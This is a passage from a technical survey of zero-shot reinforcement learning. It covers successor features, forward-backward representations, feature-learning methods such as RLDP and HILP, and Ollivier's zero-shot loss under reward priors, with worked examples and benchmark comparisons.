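| Go to D | (0, 9) | (0, 9) |

For $z = (1, 0.4)$, the highest value at H is 9, for going to A and then staying put. In A, staying is the best action, so the agent earns 9 starting from H. The shuttle policy alone would earn 4.74, and the stay-put policy would earn nothing. For $z = (0.4, 1)$, the same library leads the agent from H to D, which is also optimal.

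But if the agent starts in B and only D has a reward, neither stored policy reaches D after either action available in B, so all the values are zero. The agent may then stay in B forever instead of earning 8.1.

Di Ventura and colleagues give a bound for libraries in which each policy $\pi_i$ is optimal for its own weights $z_i$. The loss in return from using a limited library is at most $\frac{2}{1-\gamma}$ times the largest length of the feature vector times the distance from $z$ to the nearest $z_i$. Keeping this loss small requires a policy with weights near every likely $z$, and the number of policies needed grows quickly with $d$. The agent also has to compare all the policies at test time.

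### One network for all task vectors

Borsa and colleagues avoided the library in 2018 with universal successor features approximators. A single network takes $z$ as an additional input and learns the successor features of a whole family of policies:

$$\psi(s,a,z) = \psi^{\pi_z}(s,a), \qquad \pi_z(s) = \arg\max_a \psi(s,a,z)^\top z.$$

Each policy is indexed by the weights of the reward for which it should be optimal, so the agent no longer has to search for a policy. The proof of optimality is the same as for forward-backward representations. For the reward $\varphi^\top z$, the Q-function of $\pi_z$ is $\psi(s,a,z)^\top z$, and $\pi_z$ is greedy with respect to it, so it is optimal.

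During training, the algorithm draws $z$ at random and reduces the error in the Bellman equation. One version of the loss corrects all $d$ entries of $\psi$. Touati and colleagues got better results from a version that corrects only the number $\psi(s,a,z)^\top z$, which is all the policy uses. Evaluating the policy for one $z$ on the reward for another, as generalised policy improvement does, still requires the full vector.

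### What the regression leaves out

When a reward arrives, the agent looks for the weighted sum of features closest to it on the data. This is ordinary linear regression:

$$z_r = \arg\min_z \mathbb{E}_{s\sim\rho}\big[(r(s)-\varphi(s)^\top z)^2\big] = \big(\mathbb{E}_\rho[\varphi\varphi^\top]\big)^{-1}\,\mathbb{E}_\rho[\varphi\, r].$$

The inverse matrix corrects for features that overlap. It may not exist when there are few samples, so *Exploration and Online Transfer with Behavioral Foundation Models* adds a small multiple of the identity matrix before inverting.

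If the reward lies in the span of the features, meaning that some weighted sum reproduces it exactly, the regression recovers the right weights. Otherwise it leaves a remainder $e(s) = r(s) - \varphi(s)^\top z_r$, which is uncorrelated with every feature over the data. The true value of any policy is then

$$Q^\pi_r(s,a) = \psi^\pi(s,a)^\top z_r + \sum_{s'} M^\pi(s,a,s')\,e(s').$$

The agent maximises the first term and ignores the second, which can be as large as $\max|e|/(1-\gamma)$ for both the agent's chosen policy and the optimal one. The bound for a forward-backward agent with a fixed $B$, $2\max|e|/(1-\gamma)$, therefore applies here too.

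The data distribution affects the result even when the user supplies the full reward function. Suppose one feature is 1 in both A and B, the other is 1 in D, and the reward is 1 in A and −1 in B. If the data contain A and B equally often, the regression gives $z = (0,0)$. If A is three times as common as B, the first weight becomes 0.5. The agent then earns either 9 or −9 from H, depending on how it breaks the tie between A and B.

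The regression weights errors by how common each state is in the data, whereas the loss in return depends on which states the policies visit. A poor fit in a state that is rare in the data adds little to the regression error, but it can greatly reduce the return if that state is the goal.

The part of a reward that the features cannot express does no harm in one special case, when the transition probabilities factor exactly as $P(s'|s,a) = \chi(s,a)^\top\mu(s')\rho(s')$ and the features are $\mu$. Touati and colleagues prove that the agent then has an optimal policy for every reward, because rewards with the same weights also have the same expected value after every action. They add that physical systems are never close to this case, since the state barely changes from one step to the next.

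More features leave less of the reward undescribed but make the policies harder to learn. Di Ventura and colleagues measured this in a grid of four rooms with 104 cells, where each feature marks one block of cells. As the blocks became smaller, the error from describing the reward disappeared, but the error in the learned successor features grew because one model had to cover a larger space of task vectors. Generalised policy improvement with a fixed library also had a growing search error. Forward-backward representations had no separate reward error, but their imperfect factorisation introduced an error of its own. The total errors of the three methods were similar.

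### Features chosen by hand

The features are easy to choose if the tasks are known. Di Ventura and colleagues point out that a single reward can be its own feature, with a weight of 1. A designer who knows the ten rewards of interest can use all ten as features, and the agent can then handle any weighted mixture of them.

When the tasks aren't known in advance, even an accurate description of the state can fail as a set of features. Touati and colleagues found this in a maze, where the coordinates $(x, y)$ describe the agent's position completely. A weighted sum of $x$ and $y$ gives a reward that rises steadily in one direction, so it can send the agent towards a wall or a corner but cannot describe a goal in the middle of a room. Several methods that learn features by compressing the state or predicting its changes did badly there, probably because the coordinates were already a good representation,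 so there was little left to learn.

Adding $x^2$ and $y^2$ to the features $x$ and $y$ would help in an open square. The negative squared distance to a goal $(g_x, g_y)$ is then a weighted sum of the four features, $-x^2 - y^2 + 2g_x x + 2g_y y$, plus a constant. Choosing features therefore means choosing which rewards the agent can represent, which is a different problem from describing the state compactly.

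*Exploration and Online Transfer with Behavioral Foundation Models* uses two kinds of features on a 9-by-9 grid. The first kind marks which cluster of cells the agent is in. If the clusters were 3-by-3 blocks and a single cell had a reward of 1, the regression would give all nine cells in its block a reward of 1/9. The agent would reach that block but have no reason to move to the rewarded cell. The second kind comes from the graph Laplacian, which describes how the cells connect.

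### Laplacian eigenfunctions

Wu and colleagues (2018) learn Laplacian features from pairs of consecutive states $s, s'$ and independently drawn states $s''$. With $\lambda$ as a weight, the loss is

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\lVert\varphi(s)-\varphi(s')\rVert^2\big] + \lambda\,\mathbb{E}\big[(\varphi(s)^\top\varphi(s''))^2 - \lVert\varphi(s)\rVert^2 - \lVert\varphi(s'')\rVert^2\big].$$

The first term makes features change little from one step to the next, and on its own would make them constant. The second term prevents this by pushing the average of $\varphi\varphi^\top$ towards the identity matrix, so that the features vary and do not duplicate one another. The resulting features are the smoothest independent functions on the environment's states, where smoothness is measured along the steps taken by the policy that gathered the data.

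On a ring of 12 cells, for example, the mean squared change per random step is 0.27 for the cosine of the agent's angle, scaled to unit variance, and 4 for a feature that alternates between 1 and −1. Minimizing the loss therefore gives the sine and cosine as the first non-constant features, the same two coordinates that were enough to reach any cell in the earlier ring example. However, Touati and colleagues note that there is still no precise theoretical link between such features and performance on later tasks.

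### Hilbert representations

Park and colleagues (2024) proposed Hilbert representations, or HILP, which arrange states so that the distance between two feature vectors reflects the number of steps between the states. Writing $D(s,g) = \lVert\varphi(s)-\varphi(g)\rVert$ for the distance, and $\bar D$ for its slowly updated copy, the loss is

$$\mathbb{E}_{s,s',g}\Big[\ell_\tau\big(D(s,g) - \mathbb{1}[s\neq g] - \gamma \bar D(s',g)\big)\Big].$$

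The quantity in brackets is positive when the estimated distance from $s$ to $g$ exceeds one step plus the discounted distance from $s'$. The function $\ell_\tau$ squares this quantity and gives it more weight when it is positive. The loss therefore penalizes overestimates more than underestimates, and the estimated distances approach those of the shortest paths in the data.

The method then trains a policy for every direction $z$ with the reward $(\varphi(s')-\varphi(s))^\top z$, which is larger the farther the agent moves in that direction in feature space. For a new task, regression again finds the best $z$. Di Ventura and colleagues do not count HILP as a successor-feature method, because it learns values for these rewards directly, but its rewards lead to the same policies as the successor-feature reward $\varphi(s')^\top z$. The discounted sum of $(\varphi(s_{t+1})-\varphi(s_t))^\top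 z$ equals $(1-\gamma)$ times the discounted sum of $\varphi(s_{t+1})^\top z$, minus $\varphi(s_0)^\top z$, and the agent cannot influence the last term.

Distances between points cannot represent every environment. In the four-state example, the agent can go from H to D in one step and can never return, but the distance between two points is the same in both directions. Even if the agent could return from D, A, B and D would each be one step from H and two steps from one another. H would have to be the midpoint of all three pairs, which is impossible in any number of dimensions.

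### Proto successor measures

Agarwal and colleagues base their proto successor measures on a property that all policies share. The time spent in a state must equal the starting time there plus $\gamma$ times the time flowing in from other states. Written for state-action pairs, these equations are linear and do not mention the policy. The four-state environment has nine state-action pairs and four such equations, so from a given start, five numbers are enough to specify the discounted times of any policy. In general, every successor measure density has the form

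$$m^\pi(s,a,s') = \Phi(s,a,s')^\top y + b(s,a,s'),$$

where $\Phi$ and $b$ are common to all policies and only the list of weights $y$ depends on $\pi$.

To learn the common part, the method generates many policies from discrete codes $c$ and fits their successor measures together. Jajoo, Sikchi and colleagues (2026), in *Regularized Latent Dynamics Prediction Is a Strong Baseline for Behavioral Foundation Models*, write the model as $m_c(s,a,s') = \psi(s,a)\,w(c)\,\varphi(s')$, where $w(c)$ contains the weights for code $c$. With the successor measure counted from the current state, the loss is

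$$\tfrac12\,\mathbb{E}\big[(m_c(s,a,s') - \gamma\,\bar m_c(s_1,\pi_c(s_1),s'))^2\big] - \mathbb{E}\big[m_c(s,a,s)\big].$$

This is the forward-backward loss, except that the policies are fixed in advance. Training therefore never maximises over the model's own estimates, a step that can make learning unstable. The features $\varphi$ should be able to describe where many kinds of policies go, including bad ones.

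With discrete actions, the agent finds the best $y$ for a new reward by solving an optimisation problem with the constraint that the time spent in any state cannot be negative. With continuous actions, the method is used only to learn features, and the agent then uses universal successor features to find a policy for the new reward.

### Predicting the next latent state

A simpler way to learn features is to predict the features of the next state from the current features and the action:

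$$\mathbb{E}\big[\lVert f(\varphi(s),a) - \bar\varphi(s')\rVert^2\big],$$

where $\bar\varphi$ is a slowly updated copy of $\varphi$. The loss is meant to keep whatever matters for the consequences of actions, and it involves no policy and no sum over the future. But a network that gives every state the same features has zero loss.

TD-JEPA, which Bagatella and colleagues published in 2026, predicts the long-term future in the same way. For random $z$ and the next action $a_1 = \pi_z(s')$, its loss is

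$$\mathbb{E}\big[\lVert T(\varphi(s),a,z) - \bar\varphi(s') - \gamma\,\bar T(\bar\varphi(s'),a_1,z)\rVert^2\big].$$

The same loss trains the features $\varphi$ and the predictor $T$, which learns their successor features. This addresses the problem that features chosen by one loss may not work well for a second loss that trains successor features on top of them. Di Ventura and colleagues call this problem the "curse of $\varphi$". If $\gamma$ is set to 0, the loss reduces to predicting the next state. Constant features can still make the loss zero, so the loss alone does not rule out collapse.

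Jajoo and colleagues went back to the simpler loss and asked whether it is enough. Their method, regularized latent dynamics prediction (RLDP), encodes a starting state as $h_0 = \varphi(s_0)$ and applies the prediction network repeatedly to the recorded actions, without looking at the later states. It minimises

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t=1}^{H}\lVert h_t - \bar\varphi(s_t)\rVert^2\Big] + \lambda\,\big\lVert \mathbb{E}[\varphi\varphi^\top] - I\big\rVert_F^2, \qquad h_{t+1} = f(h_t,a_t),$$

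where the second term is the sum of the squared differences between the entries of the two matrices. The horizon $H$ was 1 or 5 steps, and values up to 20 made little difference.

Without the second term, the slowly updated copy still kept the features from collapsing completely, but the cosine similarity between the features of different states rose throughout training. Jajoo and colleagues call this a mild form of collapse and say that it shrinks the set of rewards for which the agent can learn optimal policies. Strictly, the span of the features loses a dimension only when one feature becomes an exact linear combination of the others. Until then, the rewards remain in the span but require extreme weights. If state A has the features (1, 0.01) and state B has (1, −0.01), a reward of 1 in A and 0 in B requires the weights $z = (0.5, 50)$. An error of 0.01 in the second successor feature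 then shifts the estimated value by 0.5.

The orthogonality term removes the problem by pushing the features of independently drawn states towards right angles. RLDP also rescales every feature vector to length $\sqrt d$, so changes in length cannot satisfy the condition. A weight of $\lambda = 0.01$ was enough to stop the similarity from rising and improve returns significantly, and $\lambda = 1$ worked best.

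Jajoo and colleagues prove that the agent's shortfall goes to zero as the loss does, apart from errors in the policy network. They assume that the reward lies in the span of the features and that the data cover the relevant behaviour. The bound contains a factor of $1/(1-\gamma)^2$, which is 10,000 at a discount factor of 0.99. If the coverage term equals 1, the loss must fall below about 0.0004 for the bound to be informative, while the feature vectors in the main experiments have a squared length of 512. The result does not show which rewards the features can describe.

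### How well next-state prediction works

Jajoo and colleagues ran their main comparison on ExoRL, a collection of datasets that exploration algorithms gathered without rewards. The agents control four simulated bodies, each with four tasks, and every method used 512 features and the same number of training steps. The table gives each body's average return over its four tasks, with four random seeds.

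| Body | Untrained features | Forward-backward | Proto successor measures | RLDP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walker | 198 | 764 | 712 | 624 |
| Cheetah | 128 | 377 | 434 | 436 |
| Quadruped | 171 | 554 | 546 | 613 |
| Point mass | 183 | 610 | 629 | 671 |

The three learned methods average 576, 580 and 586 overall, which suggests they perform about equally well. Individual results vary a lot. Most of the forward-backward agent's lead on the walker comes from one task, flipping, where it scored 977 against 493 for RLDP. In a second comparison, where each method used its own preferred number of features, the forward-backward agent scored only 206 on that task. The second comparison somewhat favours RLDP, because Jajoo and colleagues tried five feature counts for RLDP, their own method, and kept the best for each body, but took the counts for the other methods from earlier work.

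RLDP did better on datasets that cover few behaviours. Six datasets from the D4RL benchmark contain the movements of partly trained agents, sometimes mixed with those of experts. On a scale where an expert scores about 100, RLDP averaged 74 over ten seeds, HILP 64, the forward-backward agent 49 and proto successor measures 46. RLDP was significantly better than the forward-backward agent on all six datasets and better than HILP on three.

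Jajoo and colleagues attribute this to the other methods using policies while learning features. When a policy picks an action missing from the data, the Bellman equation relies on a value that no observation can correct, and the errors enter the features. In a smaller test on three of the datasets, they trained features with different combinations of losses. On the walker, prediction with orthogonality scored 101, and adding the forward-backward loss reduced this to 27. On the half-cheetah, the score was 89 with or without the forward-backward loss.

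These tests are weak evidence of how well the features handle a range of rewards, because each dataset has a single reward and the features only have to describe that one. An agent whose features were trained only to be orthogonal, with no prediction, scored 95 on the walker. The policies were also trained with an extra loss that kept them close to the recorded actions.

The hardest test used a simulated human body with 69 action dimensions and 45 tasks. Jajoo and colleagues trained 256 features on recorded data and froze them, then trained the policies through 20 million steps of interaction, guided by human motion data. They compared the results with those of an agent that had learned its features and policies together over 30 million steps. RLDP beat this agent on several arm-raising tasks, in one case by 211 to 87, but scored 98 against 199 for sitting on the ground and 5 against 226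 for crouching. RLDP was competitive with the other frozen-feature methods, but all of them fell well short on tasks such as crawling and turning.

### Fixing the backward function or learning it

The two approaches are closer than they first appear. Touati and colleagues show that the forward function is itself a set of successor features. Let $C = \mathbb{E}_\rho[BB^\top]$ and take the features $\varphi = C^{-1}B$. Inserting the factorisation $M^{\pi_z} = F^\top B\,\rho$ into the definition of successor features gives

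$$\psi(s,a,z) = \mathbb{E}_{s'\sim\rho}\big[\varphi(s')B(s')^\top\big]F(s,a,z) = C^{-1}C\,F(s,a,z) = F(s,a,z).$$

Regressing a reward on these features also gives $z_r = \mathbb{E}_\rho[r\,B]$, the forward-backward formula. When $B$ is orthonormal, $C$ is the identity, so the features equal $B$.

A designer who fixes $B$ and trains only $F$ therefore has an agent with universal successor features. Jajoo and colleagues train RLDP's policies this way. When they tried the ordinary successor-feature loss on the same frozen features, the average return on the quadruped fell from 613 to 270, while on the cheetah it stayed about the same, at 440 against 436. They used the version of the loss that corrects the full vector, and the version that Touati and colleagues preferred might have narrowed the gap.

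If $B$ is trained too, the method learns its features, and training adjusts them to best reproduce the successor measures of its own policies. Collapse is then no longer a solution. Successor features satisfy their Bellman equation when $\varphi$ and $\psi$ are both zero, but $F$ and $B$ cannot match a successor measure if they are zero, because its total is always positive. The forward-backward loss also includes an orthogonality term, but mainly to fix the scale of $F$ and $B$.

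Several other ways of learning features also factorise a description of where the agent goes, but they differ in which policies they describe. Contrastive learning, which gives similar features to states that lie close on the same path, approximately factorises the successor measure of the policy that gathered the data. Proto successor measures use a range of policies fixed in advance. A forward-backward agent uses policies meant to be optimal for some reward, which ties its features most closely to the eventual tasks but makes them depend on value estimates that may be wrong.

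With a finite $d$, both approaches are exactly optimal only for a $d$-dimensional family of rewards. Touati and colleagues argue that the practical advantage of forward-backward training is that $d$ can grow without another criterion for choosing features. It also came out ahead in their tests of ten feature learners, where Laplacian features were the only consistent alternative. An advantage of fixed features is that a designer can check them before training any policy, by regressing a few rewards of interest on them to see how much of each reward the agent would ignore.

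## The view that training should maximise expected return under a prior on rewards

Researchers score a zero-shot agent by averaging its returns over a series of test rewards. Forward-backward training does not optimise that average, and neither do most methods for learning successor features. In *Tackling the Zero-Shot RL Loss Directly*, Ollivier proposes training on the average itself. The test rewards are unknown during training, so this requires a reward prior, a probability distribution over the reward functions that a user might supply. Ollivier shows that, for several very general priors, an agent can learn directly from the average return.

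### The zero-shot loss

A zero-shot agent has a rule $\Phi$ that turns a reward $r$ into a task vector $z = \Phi(r)$, and a policy $\pi_z$ for each task vector. If $\beta$ is the reward prior, the zero-shot loss is

$$\ell_\beta(\Phi,\pi) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{r\sim\beta}\,\mathbb{E}_{s_0}\big[V_r^{\pi_{\Phi(r)}}(s_0)\big],$$

where $V_r^{\pi}(s_0)$ is the expected return of policy $\pi$ on reward $r$ from the starting state $s_0$. To estimate it, one draws a reward from the prior, computes its task vector, runs the matching policy and records the return. The minus sign turns a high return into a low loss. Di Ventura and colleagues also define the problem by a distribution of test rewards, which they treat as unknown during training.

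Other researchers had already trained on explicit priors. In 2024, Frans and colleagues used rewards computed by random neural networks, and *Improving Zero-Shot Offline RL via Behavioral Task Sampling* (2026) treats training on randomly generated rewards as a distinct family of methods. Ollivier objects that it is unclear how much the results depend on the choice of network. He prefers priors that assume as little as possible, and expects them to produce useful features anyway because the environment's dynamics supply the structure.

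### Four priors

The white-noise prior is a Gaussian distribution over reward functions:

$$\beta(r) \propto \exp\big(-\tfrac12\lVert r\rVert_\rho^2\big), \qquad \lVert r\rVert_\rho^2 = \mathbb{E}_{s\sim\rho}[r(s)^2].$$

In a finite environment, the rewards in different states are independent under the prior, with mean 0 and variance $1/\rho(s)$. If the data cover the four-state environment equally, each state's reward has a standard deviation of 2. The reward in a state with only 1% of the data would have a standard deviation of 10, so the prior allows larger rewards where data are scarce.

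The Dirichlet prior has the same form but uses a norm that penalises rewards for changing between consecutive states in the data:

$$\lVert r\rVert_{\mathrm{Dir}}^2 = \mathbb{E}\big[(r(s_t)-r(s_{t+1}))^2\big] + \alpha\lVert r\rVert_\rho^2.$$

The small positive weight $\alpha$ is needed because the first term is zero for a constant reward. The same notion of smoothness defines Laplacian features. On a ring of 12 cells with $\alpha = 0.1$, a reward pattern that follows the cosine of the agent's angle has about 11 times the variance of one that alternates between neighbouring cells. Under white noise, the two have equal variance.

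The goal-reaching prior covers sparse rewards. It picks a state $s^*$ at random from the data and sets the reward to $1/\rho(s^*)$ there and 0 elsewhere. The factor $1/\rho(s^*)$ keeps the values from vanishing in a continuous space.

The scattered prior combines $k$ such goals with random weights $w_i$, which may be negative:

$$r(s) = c_k\sum_{i=1}^{k} w_i\,\frac{\mathbb{1}[s=s_i]}{\rho(s_i)}.$$

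The number of goals can also be random. A single goal with a weight of 1 gives the goal-reaching prior. If the weights come from a standard normal distribution and $c_k = 1/\sqrt{k}$, the scattered prior approaches white noise as $k$ grows.

### The best policy for a task vector

Ollivier proves that the best policy for a given $z$ is the optimal policy for the average of all rewards that share that $z$, weighted by their probability under the prior. The proof relies on returns being linear in the reward, so for a fixed policy, the average return over several rewards equals the return on the average reward.

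Suppose two equally likely rewards share a task vector in the four-state environment. One is 1 in A and 0.6 in B, and the other is 1 in D and 0.6 in B. Their average is 0.5 in A, 0.6 in B and 0.5 in D. From H, the best shared policy goes to B and stays there, for a return of 5.4 under either reward. Going to A and staying there would return 9 under the first reward and 0 under the second, an average of 4.5. The best shared policy is therefore not optimal for either reward.

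The result also means that uncertainty about the reward gives the agent no reason to act randomly. Any policy that maximises expected return under the prior is optimal for some reward, and if the highest average reward is at a state the agent can reach and stay in, the policy takes the agent there and keeps it there.

For the white-noise prior, one can calculate the average reward exactly. Suppose the agent computes $z$ by regressing the reward on its features, as successor-feature methods do. Under white noise, the part of the reward that the features can express is independent of the remainder, which has a mean of zero. Knowing $z$ therefore reveals nothing about the remainder, and the average of all rewards that share $z$ is

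$$r_z(s) = \varphi(s)^\top z.$$

Universal successor features train their policies for the part of the reward that is a linear combination of the features, and ignore the rest. Under a white-noise prior, this is the best the agent can do on average. Successor features thus implicitly assume a prior in which rewards in different states are independent. Researchers often draw the task vector $z$ during training in a way that fits the same prior. For example, *The Laplacian Keyboard* (2026) draws it uniformly from a sphere, which for orthonormal features gives the same distribution of directions as white noise.

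If real rewards vary smoothly, a high reward in one state makes a high reward in a nearby state more likely, and the agent should use this. Ollivier extends the result to every Gaussian prior by replacing the inner products in the regression with those defined by the prior. The Dirichlet version needs the differences between the rewards of consecutive states, which users cannot always supply. In a goal-reaching task, for instance, the agent usually does not know which state would follow the goal.

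The formula fails for goal-reaching. If the features are the position $(x, y)$ in a maze, the regression gives every goal its own $z$, and so its own policy. The average reward for that $z$ is then the reward for that one goal, and an agent trained on the goal-reaching prior could learn to go straight to the goal. An ordinary successor-feature agent is trained to maximise $\varphi^\top z$, which is linear in position and so cannot peak at a goal in the middle of a room. The coordinates contain enough information for goal-reaching, but the successor-feature policies are trained under the wrong prior.

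### Training the features

Combining these results gives a loss that an algorithm can minimise. Let $\mu_z$ be the occupancy measure of $\pi_z$, and let $C = \mathbb{E}_\rho[\varphi\varphi^\top]$. Under white noise, the task vectors follow a Gaussian distribution with covariance $C^{-1}$, and the zero-shot loss becomes

$$(1-\gamma)\,\ell_\beta = -\,\mathbb{E}_z\Big[\,z^\top\,\mathbb{E}_{\mu_z}[\varphi]\,\Big], \qquad z \sim N(0, C^{-1}).$$

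The formula no longer contains the reward function, so one can simply draw the $d$ numbers in $z$ instead of a full white-noise reward, which is impossible to draw in a continuous space. Rescaling the features has no effect. If all the features double, the typical $z$ halves and the product stays the same.

Ollivier outlines an algorithm that repeats four steps:

1. It draws a batch of task vectors from $N(0, C^{-1})$, using a running estimate of $C$.
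2. It improves each policy $\pi_z$ for the reward $\varphi(s)^\top z$, with any standard reinforcement learning method.
3. It updates a model of how often each policy visits each state. To do so, it learns the successor measure from stored transitions and averages it over starting states.
4. It adjusts the features to increase $\varphi(s)^\top z$ in the states that $\pi_z$ visits.

Changing the features also changes $C$, and therefore which task vectors are likely. The algorithm can account for this with an extra gradient term, or keep the features close to orthonormal so that $C$ barely changes. The model in step 3 may factorise as $F(s,a,z)^\top B(s',z)$, but $B$ has to depend on $z$, because with a fixed $B$ the best features would be $B$ itself.

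For sparse priors, the algorithm draws goals and weights, computes $z$ from them, and trains the policy on the reward itself. Since several sets of goals can lead to the same $z$, training averages over their rewards without needing a formula for the average. The algorithm then updates the features so that the policy spends more time at goals with positive weights and less at those with negative weights. The zero-shot loss for a mixture of priors is the weighted sum of their separate losses, so the algorithm can alternate between priors while training one set of features and policies.

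### Variational intrinsic successor features

*Fast Task Inference with Variational Intrinsic Successor Features* (Hansen, Dabney and colleagues, 2019) had already introduced a similar loss, derived differently, from work on how an agent could learn many distinguishable behaviours without a reward. Its method, VISR, maximises the mutual information between the task vector $z$ and the states the agent visits, which measures how well an observer could guess $z$ from a visited state.

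The observer in VISR is a learned probability distribution $q(z|s)$. Because $z$ comes from a fixed distribution, maximising the mutual information means making $z$ as predictable as possible from the state. The agent can work towards this by using $\log q(z|s)$ as its reward, but successor features need a reward of the form $\varphi(s)^\top z$. Hansen and colleagues therefore gave $z$ and $\varphi(s)$ unit length and used a von Mises–Fisher distribution, a bell-shaped distribution on a sphere, for $q$. This makes $\log q(z|s)$ equal to $\varphi(s)^\top z$ up to a constant.

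In training, VISR draws a random direction $z$, runs a policy that maximises $\varphi^\top z$, and then increases $\varphi^\top z$ in the states the policy visited. Ollivier points out that the same steps minimise the zero-shot loss under white noise, apart from the scaling. VISR draws $z$ from the unit sphere instead of from $N(0, C^{-1})$, and it gives every feature vector unit length, which doesn't make $C$ the identity matrix. Ollivier therefore says that VISR "almost" optimises expected return, and that its choice of a von Mises–Fisher distribution, which seemed arbitrary, has a justification.

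His algorithm also differs in how it estimates which states each policy visits. VISR runs each policy and averages over the states it reaches, which gives noisy estimates and requires access to the environment during training. A learned model of the occupancy measure can be trained on a fixed dataset, but it introduces its own errors.

Hansen and colleagues tested VISR on 57 Atari games. The agent played each game for 250 million steps without rewards, then saw rewards for 100,000 steps and used regression to find a five-number task vector. On a scale where random play scores 0 and a human scores 100, VISR averaged 109, compared with 40 for a version whose features came from an untrained network. But its median score was 9, and it reached human level in 12 games, so very high scores in a few games account for most of the average.

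Regression also did better than the simpler method of trying 50 random task vectors and keeping the best, which averaged 64 with the same data. *APS* (2021), a later method based on VISR, attributes part of VISR's weakness to poor exploration. The Atari scores cannot separate the effect of exploration from that of feature quality.

### Why the best features can be narrow

Suppose the agent has only one feature, so $z$ is a single number. In the four-state environment, with H as the starting state, equal data coverage and a white-noise prior, scale the feature so that $C = 1$. When $z$ is positive, the best policy goes to the state where the feature is highest, and when $z$ is negative, it goes to the state where the feature is lowest. The expected return is then

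$$\frac{9}{\sqrt{2\pi}}\,\big(\max_s\varphi(s) - \min_s\varphi(s)\big).$$

Only the feature's highest and lowest values contribute to expected return, and any other nonzero value uses up part of the fixed total size. The best feature is therefore $\sqrt2$ in one state, $-\sqrt2$ in another and 0 elsewhere. If the two states are A and D, then $z$ is proportional to the reward in A minus the reward in D, and the agent goes to whichever state has the higher reward. Its expected return is 10.2. With a feature that has the same value in A and B and contrasts them with D, the expected return is 8.3. An agent that knew all four rewards would have an expected return of 18.5.

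Ollivier proves the same result for any number of states when the agent can jump directly from each state to any other. The result also holds approximately when the agent can reach every state and stay there, provided the discount factor is close to 1, because the time spent travelling then matters little. With one feature, the best agent compares the rewards in two states and moves to the better one, ignoring all other states even if one has a far larger reward.

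Training moves towards such features through what he calls a "rich-get-richer" dynamic. Suppose the feature starts at 0.5 in A and 0.4 in B. When $z$ is positive, the policy goes to A, so step 4 of the algorithm raises the feature only in A. Because the total size is fixed, the value in B shrinks towards zero. A small initial difference can therefore decide which state the feature ends up concentrated on. Methods that learn a diverse set of skills have a similar tendency, which helps make the skills distinct but can make them too specialised.

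A smoother prior does not solve the problem, because under any Gaussian prior, including the Dirichlet prior, an agent with one feature still compares the rewards in just two states. The prior only affects which two. Under the Dirichlet prior, nearby states tend to have similar rewards, so the agent learns more by comparing distant ones. On a ring, it would compare two opposite cells.

The sparse priors have the opposite effect. If the reward is at a single unknown goal, a feature that is zero almost everywhere gives the same $z$ for nearly every goal, so the features have to vary across the whole space to locate the goal. For the goal-reaching prior alone, the features only need to differ between states. In a finite environment, a single feature that gives each state a different number would in principle be enough.

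Narrow features also make the agent unreliable when the user labels only a few states. If an environment has 100 equally common states and the user labels 10 random samples, there is an 82% chance that the samples include neither of the two states that a narrow feature uses, in which case the agent computes $z = 0$. Ollivier's loss does not penalise this failure because it assumes that the reward is fully known at test time.

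When a method learns only one feature, the result depends on how the method scales it. In VISR, a single feature of unit length must be 1 or −1 in every state, so it splits the states into two groups and cannot be zero anywhere. With five features on a 10-by-10 grid, Hansen and colleagues found that weighted sums of the learned features divided the grid in many different ways, and that the resulting values covered distinct regions. VISR's small departure from the zero-shot loss may therefore be useful, although one small grid is little evidence.

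### Mixed priors and a penalty on variance

Ollivier regards the narrow features as the correct solution to the loss. If they seem undesirable, he thinks the prior does not match the rewards people care about. He would prefer to fix this by mixing dense and sparse priors, so that the features have to work for both, but he says it is unclear how much this would help.

He also considers changing the loss so that it penalises differences in return between rewards as well as low average returns:

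$$-\,\mathbb{E}_{r}[V_r] + \lambda\,\mathrm{Var}_{r}[V_r],$$

where $V_r$ is the agent's return on reward $r$, averaged over starting states. Under white noise, this penalty discourages policies from concentrating on a few states. For example, an agent that goes from H to A and stays collects the reward in H once and the reward in A with a total weight of 9. Before anything is known about the reward, its return has a standard deviation of 18.1. An agent that moves back and forth between H and A divides its time between two independent rewards, which lowers the standard deviation to 14.2.

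The penalty is hard to use in the algorithm above. The model of the occupancy measure is supposed to describe where a policy goes, so penalising it would make the description wrong without changing the policy. Forward-backward training is easier to modify because $B$ provides both the features and the model of where the policies go. A penalty there could also prevent $B$ from becoming too narrow. Other options are to smooth the features or add randomness to the policies, but Ollivier considers it more principled to change the loss.

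Part of the problem comes from computing $z$ in a single linear step. Cetin, Touati and Ollivier (2025), in *Finer Behavioral Foundation Models via Auto-Regressive Features and Advantage Weighting*, instead compute $z$ in stages. The features in the second stage depend on the result of the first:

$$z_1 = \mathbb{E}_\rho[r(s)\varphi_1(s)], \qquad z_2 = \mathbb{E}_\rho[r(s)\varphi_2(s,z_1)].$$

In a maze, $z_1$ could encode which half has the higher rewards, and $z_2$ could then encode more detail about that half. Two stages are provably enough, in principle, to represent any rule for turning rewards into task vectors. Training two-stage features under a Gaussian prior is harder because the covariance $C$ in the second stage depends on $z_1$.

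### The best features near a reference policy

Ollivier (2025), in *Which Features are Best for Successor Features?*, derives the best features exactly under stronger assumptions. The agent must stay close to a reference policy $\pi_0$, such as the policy that collected the data. Each step therefore carries a penalty equal to a temperature $T$ times the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the agent's policy and $\pi_0$, a measure of how much their action probabilities differ. The temperature is large, and the results ignore errors of order $1/T^2$. The agent computes successor features only for $\pi_0$, uses them to estimate the Q-function $\hat Q$ for a new reward, and acts according to

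$$\pi(a|s) \propto \pi_0(a|s)\,\exp\big(\hat Q(s,a)/T\big).$$

The advantage of an action is its Q-value minus the average Q-value in that state under $\pi_0$. If $A$ is the true advantage function and $\hat A$ the estimate, then the agent's penalised return exceeds that of $\pi_0$ by about

$$\frac{1}{2T(1-\gamma)}\Big(\lVert A\rVert_\rho^2 - \lVert \hat A - A\rVert_\rho^2\Big).$$

An error that raises the values of all actions in a state equally does no harm, because it does not affect the choice between them. The best features are therefore the reward functions with the largest advantages relative to their own size, which are the rewards for which the agent's choices matter most.

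The Bellman error, which measures how far $\hat Q$ is from satisfying the Bellman equation, does not help find these features. Ollivier proves that its squared size, averaged over white-noise or goal-reaching rewards, equals the number of state-action pairs minus the number of independent features, so any ten independent features have the same average error, whether or not they are useful.

For policies that stay close to $\pi_0$, the best features are the same for white-noise, goal-reaching and scattered rewards. The gain in return is then a quadratic function of the reward, so its average depends only on the variances and correlations of the rewards, which are the same for white noise and goal-reaching. In the direct approach, where white noise produces narrow features, the agent is free to go straight to the best state, so the gain is no longer quadratic and the type of reward makes a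 difference.

In a deterministic environment with a discount factor close to 1, the best features are the largest eigenfunctions of

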